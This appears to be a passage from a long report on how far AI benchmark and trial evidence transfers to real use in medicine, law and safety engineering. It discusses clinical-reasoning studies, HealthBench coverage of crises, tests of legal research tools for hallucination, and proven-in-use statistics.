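When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they provided a complete description, which a doctor rarely gets. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, imitating how a case unfolds. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then the physical examination findings, then the laboratory results. They answered questions at each stage, and medical students marked all 16,254 answers.

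In a study led by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when it had all the information, according to the group's summary, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. But every model failed more than 80 per cent of the time on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a doctor draws up early on and then tries to rule out.

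The second figure sounds worse than it is. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research, an answer counted as a failure unless it was fully correct. Under such a rule, a model can fail while getting most of each answer right, as with the legal memo that had to meet 20 requirements. A doctor might still find a partly correct list useful. Without doctors' results on the same questions under the same rule, the figure doesn't show that the models reason worse than doctors.

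The 90 per cent score for final diagnosis applies to a setting in which someone else has already decided what to examine and which tests to run, because the researchers gave each model the next batch of information whether or not its earlier answers were right. In a clinic, a doctor who never thinks of a blood clot in the lung may never order the scan that would reveal it. The score is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants a second opinion on finished case notes than to a telephone service that advises people with new symptoms. The models are also no longer the latest. The two with the best overall scores, Grok 4 and GPT-5, both date from the summer of 2025, and newer models in the study generally did better than older ones.

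*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap in a single specialty, prenatal diagnosis. Language models equalled or beat both human doctors on exam questions that tested recall, and two models made no mistakes on the matching questions. On questions that described a patient and asked for a judgment, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the more senior doctor. The total mark alone would not have shown this difference between question types. A comparison with two doctors is weak evidence about doctors in general, but the models' own accuracy also fell on the judgment questions, so the difference does not depend on the doctors alone.

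### How few test cases concern a crisis

OpenAI designed HealthBench to be more realistic than an examination. It consists of 5,000 invented conversations about health. A grader, usually another language model, checks each reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. Developers now often report HealthBench scores when they release a model. A company that runs a mental-health helpline might take a high score as evidence that the model can deal with its callers.

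*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental-health conversations in the benchmark. Of these, about 89 (26.8 per cent) concerned postpartum depression, 15 (4.5 per cent) suicidal crisis, five (1.5 per cent) eating disorders and three (0.9 per cent) psychosis.

A test with so few conversations can miss serious faults. A model that handled suicidal crises badly 18 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of handling all 15 conversations well (0.82¹⁵). One that handled psychosis badly half the time would have a one in eight chance of handling all three conversations well.

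The number of mental health conversations in HealthBench depends on the definition used. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes sleep problems, dementia and psychiatric medication. A language model screened the 5,000 conversations, and three clinicians made the final selection of 610. Only 19 of these were mainly about suicide or self-harm. If a model that averages 60 per cent on HealthBench scored zero on all 19, its overall score would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a drop to notice.

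The overall score is a fairly good guide to how well a model answers ordinary mental-health questions. Flathers and colleagues scored 20 models on their subset, and the results were close to the published scores for the whole benchmark where these existed. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.51 on the subset and 0.48 overall. The mental-health scores in the *BMJ Mental Health* analysis were also close to the overall scores, within five points. The helpline could therefore use the overall score to estimate the average quality of replies to questions like those in the benchmark, but it would have to write its own cases to test replies to callers in crisis.

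The helpline also cannot assume that the newest model is the best one for its callers. Kimi K3 scored 0.568 on the subset, clearly below the 0.627 of its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5, though that difference could be due to chance. Flathers and colleagues note that these newer models had improved on general benchmarks. They also warn that the scores are not evidence that any model is safe or effective for mental-health support, because the scores measure only how well replies to fixed, invented conversations match the written criteria.

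### Two comparisons with opposite winners

Hospitals can give their doctors either general models or specialised clinical tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which look up medical literature before they answer. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. They found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better than the two clinical tools on questions from MedQA and HealthBench.

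According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, GPT-4.1 alone marked the HealthBench answers in the first version of the study. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading models tested. The public questions might also have been in the models' training data. In response, the researchers collected 100 real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written which answer.

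| System | Mean rating on 100 real queries |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The two groups thus kept the same order on real queries as on benchmark questions, and all 12 doctors ranked the three general models above the clinical tools. This is evidence that the ranking transfers from a public test to the questions doctors ask at one hospital, though the differences are modest. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or made-up information, but 100 queries are too few to say much about rare harm.

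A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. It used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In total, 149 doctors saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and said which was better. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, the Claude and Gemini models scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1.

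OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, although outside researchers agreed the plan and analysed the results. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2 per cent completed the evaluation. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence also demanded the retraction of the NYU Langone study and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but that the lead researcher stands by the work and its disclosures.

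In each study, the winner was the same kind of product that had supplied the real queries. Doctors may ask a general chatbot for help with a complicated patient and a reference tool for the evidence on a drug, so each result could be right for its own queries. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because OpenEvidence also won on some HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues tried, though by a smaller margin of 14.1 points on accuracy. The studies also tested different versions of GPT and Claude, and one rated answers singly while the other compared them in pairs. The NYU Langone team queried the clinical tools through a browser, while Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection. Length also played a part, since every system did better on accuracy in the paired comparisons when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter.

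The choice of judge also affects the results. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models mostly agreed on the winner but ranked the other systems differently. The rankings from a panel of models had almost no correlation with the doctors' (−0.07). Flathers and colleagues had found that three AI judges ranked 20 models almost identically, with correlations above 0.92. Agreement among AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for agreement with doctors, though the correlation with doctors is a rough estimate at best because it is based on only four systems.

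Neither study is much use to a hospital that wants discharge letters. Feng and colleagues deliberately left out requests for documentation and summaries. Neither study followed what doctors did with the answers or what happened to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little evidence that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes.

### From one hospital to another

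Even evidence from real patients at one hospital may not hold at another. The best-known case involves an older kind of AI, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplied the model with its record-keeping software, which many American hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

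Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

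A later study at the same university suggests one reason. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model scored well when they counted all its predictions during a hospital stay. But it did little better than guessing when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the radiology model had picked up chest drains. Such a model can score well on a records database without giving doctors any new information.

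In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it.

### Trials with real patients

Some AI systems have now done well in trials with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a system built on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, while others worked without it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the system.

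GPT-4o was also one of the models that failed to help the British public. In Nairobi, the user was a trained clinician who had examined the patient, and the system gave warnings without being asked. Penda also coached its staff in using the warnings. The same model can evidently help in one workflow and not in another, so neither study's result would have predicted the other's. The Nairobi result has limits too. OpenAI took part in the study, the reviewers judged written records, and patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

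The evidence is stronger for reading mammograms, where researchers can count cancers in a trial. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system estimated each mammogram's risk, and one radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. Between screening rounds, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group were diagnosed with cancers that screening may have missed. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers (80.5 against 73.8 per cent), raised no more false alarms and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

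The trial provides close to the evidence a Swedish screening programme would want, because it tested the whole workflow on the kind of patients the programme screens. But it used only one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. A programme elsewhere that uses other machines, or that had only one radiologist reading each image before adopting AI, would have to work out which of those differences matter.

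### What the US regulator accepts from elsewhere

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides such questions for medical devices, including software, and does not require a new clinical trial for each product. Most AI devices reach the American market after their makers show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

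This rule lets evidence about an old device support a claim about a new one, if someone names the differences and tests those that matter. It works best when the two devices do nearly the same job, such as marking suspected bleeding on brain scans. Its weakness is that small differences can add up, since the old device may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older one. If each new device is allowed to miss 2 per cent more cases than the one before, then after five generations the latest could miss 10 per cent more than the original, even though every comparison was acceptable.

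For the highest-risk devices, the FDA requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies. It lets a maker rely on foreign studies alone only if the data apply to American patients and medical practice. That condition would matter for MASAI's results because a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States.

The FDA took a different approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It asks companies to assess whether a model is credible for a stated "context of use", the specific role the model plays in answering a specific question. The company first defines the question and the context of use. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. It plans and carries out tests in proportion to that risk, then judges whether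 the results are good enough.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company wants a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home. If the model alone decides, both its influence and the harm from a mistake are high, so the company would need strong evidence for that exact use. The company might need much less evidence if a doctor also examined every patient, or if it used the model only to plan staffing.

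Many of the tools doctors use never go through either process. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The rules also depend on a product's intended use, so a general chatbot not marketed for medical use may fall outside them, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. In those cases, the hospital has to decide what evidence to require.

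## What do legal test scores show about legal work?

Lawyers in Texas and New York may have to give opposite answers to the same question, while surgeons in the two states can set a broken leg in the same way. This makes transfer harder in law than in most fields. A system can reason sensibly from a real source and still give an answer that is out of date or wrong for the client's court.

### What makes a legal answer right

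Lawyers support their answers with authority (statutes, regulations and earlier judgments). The authority must be in force, apply in the court that would hear the case, and support the point the lawyer cites it for. The lawyer must then apply it correctly to the client's facts.

*Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), gives an example. One question was whether the law can stop someone under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal region that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. One tool answered yes. That would have been right in New York, because a federal statute bans such people from having guns. But the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had ruled in 2023 that the ban was unconstitutional, and the article the tool cited even mentioned the ruling.

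In June 2024, soon after the test, the US Supreme Court overturned that ruling, so the correct answer in Texas also became yes. A benchmark that still used an answer key from that spring would now mark the correct answer as wrong.

Some evidence from one state still applies in another. A system that summarises New York statutes accurately will probably do the same for Texas statutes, because the two states use similar statutory language. A high score on questions about New York law is much weaker evidence that the system can recall or find Texas law.

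### How researchers build and mark legal benchmarks

A lawyer who answers a legal question states the rule, applies it to the facts and reaches a conclusion. Most legal benchmarks test only the conclusion, given as a multiple-choice answer or a category, according to Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*. A computer can mark such answers instantly, but it cannot easily mark a written opinion, because two good opinions may share hardly any wording.

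Lawyers can mark written opinions, but their time is expensive. Researchers pay online workers 15 to 30 dollars an hour, while a lawyer may charge more than 1,000. CUAD, a benchmark for reviewing contracts, relied on volunteers to label clauses in 500 contracts, and estimates that the work would otherwise have cost over two million dollars. Researchers with less help have to use smaller tests, often with only one lawyer checking each answer. Language models are cheaper markers, but Guha and colleagues note that the models tend to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model family. A model that struggles to answer legal questions may also struggle to mark them.

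The choice of questions can make a benchmark score too low or too high. Some benchmarks take their questions from published judgments, which contain too many close cases because parties seldom fight an obvious one to the end. Others leave out any question on which experts disagree, which leaves too many easy ones, although clients often pay lawyers for advice on the disputed questions. A firm would need to know how the questions were selected before it could guess whether its own results will be better or worse than the score.

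Benchmarks also leave out parts of the job. LegalBench, a collection of more than 160 tasks, mostly supplies the text that the model has to analyse. A lawyer usually has to find that text, and must understand the problem to know what to search for. Magesh and colleagues asked one research tool whether a court should dismiss a claim against an airline after a fatal plane crash. The tool retrieved documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent claims, although the question was about negligence.

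Clients may also leave out facts that a lawyer needs. If a client asks whether her employer can fire her for telling a colleague her salary, a lawyer would first ask where she works and whether she is a manager, since US federal law protects most private employees who discuss their pay but generally not supervisors. A multiple-choice question has to include such facts to have a single right answer, so it cannot test whether a system would ask for them. In medicine, models did far worse when they had to work with incomplete cases. Even if the client has a good claim, the lawyer may advise her not to sue because the case would cost more than she could win, and an answer key for a question of law doesn't cover that advice.

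### The test of "hallucination-free" research tools

Legal publishers have used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to try to solve the problem of finding authority. The software searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. An executive at its main rival, Thomson Reuters, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. Neither company published test results to support these claims, which rested on the design of the tools.

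Magesh and colleagues tested this with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from practice papers for the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to qualify. Another 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the name of a judge. The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024, and also to GPT-4, which had no database to search.

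People with legal training marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to reply or gave no sources for a correct statement. Another marker independently checked 48 answers and agreed with the original marker on 85.4 per cent of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
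|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so RAG helped. But their rates were still well above zero, even allowing for a margin of error of about five percentage points on the 17 per cent figures. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave incomplete answers. It hallucinated in about 46 per cent of its complete answers (17 / 37), compared with 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI and 44 per cent for the Westlaw tool.

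Many of the errors would be hard to spot. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment in which the state's highest court had struck it down. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. But when a question contained a false assumption, both tools often corrected it and cited the right authority.

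The links in Lexis+ AI's answers led to real documents, so LexisNexis could say that its claim about links was true. That is of little use to a lawyer, who needs the linked case to support the answer. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. Thomson Reuters has a better defence for Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own practical guides and so lacked many of the documents needed to answer the questions. But the company marketed those guides for general legal research, so the test matched the advertised use.

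The study is strong evidence against the vendors' claims but weaker evidence of how often a particular firm will encounter hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say they were not trying to estimate the rate in everyday use. A firm might see fewer errors if it mostly asks routine questions, or more if it works in a fast-changing area of law.

### Newer tests of legal tools

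The 2024 rates are for products that have since changed. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool shortly after the test. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises caution in using the study now, but it also describes a more recent failure. In April 2026, a federal appeal court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool, apparently after August 2025. The way the lawyer used the tool may be partly to blame, but errors can evidently still reach court.

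The *Vals Legal AI Report*, by the testing company Vals AI, compared four legal tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents, suggesting changes to a contract and putting events in order. These tasks are closer to daily work than a multiple-choice test. But in most of them the documents are supplied, and the only research task is about company filings, so a firm that wants to find earlier judgments would learn little from the scores.

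LexisNexis also entered its tool at first, then withdrew it from the published sections. The company may have had good reasons, but vendors that expect a poor result have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make the market look better than it is. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test its Westlaw tool, and agreed only after the team had published its first results.

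### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

A law firm buying a tool for its lawyers needs to know how good their work is with and without it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of this comparison, with law students and GPT-4. The students worked much faster with the model, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and not on every task.

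A second trial, in October 2024, had better results with newer tools. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 law students six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a confidentiality agreement, a request for a court to combine two cases, and a letter about whether an employee could join a competitor. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model), and two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses RAG). Graders did not know which assignments had been done with AI or with which tool. The table uses figures from the 2025 working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student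 Performance*.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% | – |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% | – |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent AI made it less accurate on one assignment. However, o1-preview did improve accuracy when students had to analyse a single document supplied with the assignment. Legal benchmarks usually test this kind of task, so a good score may be better evidence that a model can read a document than that it can research a question.

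Quality did not improve on the confidentiality agreement, the only assignment that did not involve a dispute, so the overall result is a poor justification for buying a tool for contract work. But one short, fairly standard agreement is a poor sample of contracts, so this is not good evidence that the tools are useless for contracts in general.

vLex, the company behind Vincent AI, announced the results under the title *Ready for Primetime* (2025) and emphasised that its tool had produced fewer hallucinations than people working without AI. The difference was three against four, in about 250 pieces of work each. Seven errors cannot be divided between two groups more evenly than that. The contrast with o1-preview's 11 is more convincing but still uncertain. If the two tools were equally prone to independent errors, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

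The students' impressions were also unreliable. They thought o1-preview helped more with speed and Vincent AI more with quality, but quality improved more with o1-preview. A firm that judges a tool by asking a few lawyers who have tried it could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

In a later trial with about 100 students, newer tools improved performance by nearly 60 per cent, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Schwarcz, who worked on all three trials, also found that students who used AI early in a task did better later on, even after losing access to it. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he discusses this result and the risks of using AI to revise finished work.

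All three trials tested students, and the results may not hold for practising lawyers. In the GPT-4 trial, the weakest students gained the most where the model helped. Experienced lawyers already write clearly, so they might gain less, but they might also catch more errors. A trial with practising lawyers on their own kind of cases would be much better evidence for a firm, especially if it measured the time they spent checking. Hallucinations remained in the students' finished work, so they evidently did not check everything. A lawyer who does check everything will probably save less time than they did.

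### What courts and professional bodies require

Most American states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes "thoroughness and preparation". Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure the people who assist them act in line with the lawyers' own duties. A lawyer may let an assistant draft a brief but remains responsible for it, and legal scholars apply the same rule to AI. The bar associations of New York, California and Florida have published guidance on AI, and the New York guidance says that lawyers have a duty to understand the benefits and risks of the tools they use.

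A lawyer who signs a filing in a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had also ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Many lawyers have still filed papers that cite invented cases, and hundreds of court decisions have dealt with the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

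In 114 such cases analyzed by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. The count doesn't show how many filings small firms make with AI, so it can't establish that they are more careless. But small firms can least afford to test a tool themselves. A large firm can run its own evaluation, as Paul Weiss did, though it has not published the results.

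A vendor's benchmark cannot replace checking, because the score is an average over many questions and the lawyer's duty applies to each filing. If a benchmark correctly shows that 99 per cent of a tool's citations are sound, and errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations still has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99³⁰). The judge will want to know whether the lawyer read the case, which an average score does not show. The vendor also has a commercial interest in the result.

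Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers who check every statement in a tool's output lose much of the time it was supposed to save, while those who don't may breach their duties. The problem is less serious when a lawyer uses the tool to find a few cases to start from, since they would have had to read those cases anyway. If they ask it for a finished brief, they have to check everything in it.

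Independent tests can still help lawyers decide what to check. Poor searching contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations in 2024, so its users had good reason to run a second search. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, so it was more important for its users to read the cited passages. Checking every citation would still have missed some errors, because the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The software may have hidden citations to cases that were no longer good law.

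## What evidence does engineering accept from other uses?

Engineers have to approve a car's braking software in advance, using evidence from tests and earlier use, because they can't check every decision it will make on the road the way a lawyer can check every citation in a brief. They have long had written rules for when a part's record in one product counts towards its approval in another. Most of these rules are older than today's AI systems, and engineers are still working out how to apply them to trained networks.

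### Proven in use

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electronic systems whose failure could hurt someone. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts that standard to cars. Both normally require strict procedures during a part's design. If a part did not go through them, its owner can sometimes rely on its record of safe use instead, which engineers call a "proven in use" argument.

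The record of past use has to be detailed. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the user needs, among other things, the part's hours in service, a formal system for telling dangerous failures from safe ones, a list of firmware revisions, and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable" to the old one. Even a perfect record replaces only some of the usual work. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* explains that this record can replace the design rules against systematic faults, such as a programming mistake that every copy shares, but engineers must still calculate how often the hardware will fail at random.

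It is hard to tell whether two applications are comparable. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, imagines a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours in industrial plants without a dangerous failure. The plants usually run at about 100°C. In the rare cases when something goes wrong and the temperature reaches 500°C, the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the software. A new customer's plant reaches 500°C for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows this, so an assessor accepts the two uses as "sufficiently similar", the wording in IEC 61508.

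The supplier has also had to replace some of the sensor's minor chips, and the new ones report more errors in the heat. The software stores these reports in a small area of memory, which overflows if too many arrive before a restart. A restart always came before an overflow in the old plants, but in the new plant the sensor fails about every two weeks. Its safety rating allows one dangerous failure in roughly ten years. The half million hours contained almost no evidence about long periods of heat, and none about the new chips.

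Ladkin concludes that a record of safe operation counts as evidence for a new use only if the inputs have the same distribution in both uses and the supplier would have detected every failure. Applied strictly, the first condition would rule out most reuse, because no two plants are identical.

ISO 26262 relies more on judgment. *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues, 2014) summarises the rules in the standard's first edition. A company must show that its field data are relevant and sufficient. It must also analyse any later changes to the design, code, settings and environment to show that they haven't undermined the data. If the argument succeeds, the company may skip some development steps, but it must still test the component in the new vehicle. A law firm could likewise accept an AI tool's good record at another firm but still test how the tool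 works with its own database and reviewers.

### Parts designed for an unknown product

A chip maker often designs a safety-related chip before it knows which car will contain it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context", and ISO (2012) devotes a chapter of its guidance to it. The maker writes down its assumptions of use, such as that the supply voltage will stay within certain limits and that another component will check the chip's clock. The maker's evidence supports the chip's use only where those assumptions hold. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a manual from the chip maker Microchip, requires the company that builds the chip into a system to verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

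Like some car chips, a general AI model is a part designed for an unknown product. Its vendor could state that its test results assume typed English records and a doctor who reads every letter, and a hospital could check both points before relying on the results. But a chip has a limited number of connections to the rest of the car, and engineers know what passes through each one. A language model's answer can depend on a phrase that nobody thought to list as an assumption, so the hospital should treat the vendor's list as a minimum and also test the model on its own letters.

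### From aircraft to cars

Reuse becomes harder when the two products belong to industries with different standards. The European Union funded a project called OPENCOSS to make reuse easier across railways, aircraft and cars. The official description, CORDIS's *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems*, gives cost as the main reason. A change to a system could force a company to rebuild its whole body of safety evidence. The project planned a common certification language so that engineers in one industry could reuse arguments and evidence from another.

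*The role of the safety-case lexicon in cross-domain translation* (Attwood, 2013) uses a piece of monitoring software to illustrate the difficulty. American engineers developed it to check whether a military aircraft's landing gear had come down, and a European car maker wants to use it to check whether brakes have failed to operate. The software does much the same job in both, but timing matters more in the car.

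The safety documents also define the same words differently. In the American military standard, a hazard is any condition that can cause injury, death, or damage to property or the environment. In ISO 26262, it is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction. A list of hazards written under one standard may be too long or too short for the other. The ratings differ too. For cars, engineers rate an event partly by how well the people involved could control it. Evidence about landing gear will not include how a driver reacts when the brakes do not respond.

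OPENCOSS therefore compared the standards two at a time, using a "mapping" of where their terms or requirements agree and differ. An engineer uses the mapping to decide which evidence can carry over from one standard to the other and what is missing. Attwood considered a common language for safety "a very long way off" and concluded that "push-button reuse" of safety arguments is impossible, and perhaps undesirable.

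Other engineers have been more optimistic. *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains* (2017) applied such maps to a computing platform that moved from railways to aircraft, and found that they could reduce the cost of certification. eeNews Europe's *DO-178 software reuse in the ISO 26262 domain reduces cost* reports that a German team concluded that almost all documents produced under DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, are reusable for cars. The team included a software company that might profit from such reuse.

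The optimists and Attwood may both be right, because safety documents support different kinds of claim. A record that two engineers reviewed every line of code remains true when the software is moved from an aircraft to a car, but whether the software reacts quickly enough depends on the response time the car's brakes require.

### What a run without failures shows

Even when the old and new uses match, the length of a safe record limits what it can show. If a system fails in a share p of cases, it gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually reject any value of p that would make a run without failures less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot reject is given by

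(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n.

If the engineering office's system checks 1,000 load calculations without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3 per cent. For an office that checks 5,000 calculations a year, that result is consistent with up to 15 mistakes a year.

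For a part at the highest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262, a proven-in-use argument requires a rate below one safety-related incident in a billion hours. If each of the 1,000 calculations counted as an hour of operation, the bound would be one failure in about 333 hours, three million times the permitted rate. Demonstrating the required rate with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion hours without an incident. The standard requires only 70 per cent confidence, which reduces the figure to 1.2 billion hours (−ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2), as Lisner and colleagues report. A million cars, each running for 400 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in three years. The requirement is therefore realistic for a part already in a popular car, but a new part has no such record.

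The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 load calculations come from 50 templates with different numbers filled in, and the system gets each template either always right or always wrong. The office then has only 50 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 5.8 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the statistics to software whose chance of failing depends on whether it has just failed.

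### How many miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, the number of miles without a death must be at least

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

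A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years.

The time depends on the size of the fleet. At the same pace, 2,500 cars would drive 275 million miles in about six months. However, a company with that many driverless cars on the road has probably begun to sell rides, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what it could prove before it did. Ladkin complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list, that the RAND report leaves out aerospace researchers who had made the same kind of argument decades earlier.

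Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car causes injuries no more often. This result would not show whether the car causes more deaths. A car that avoids most low-speed collisions but sometimes fails to detect a lorry across a motorway could cause fewer injuries than human drivers but more deaths.

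### Using what engineers already know

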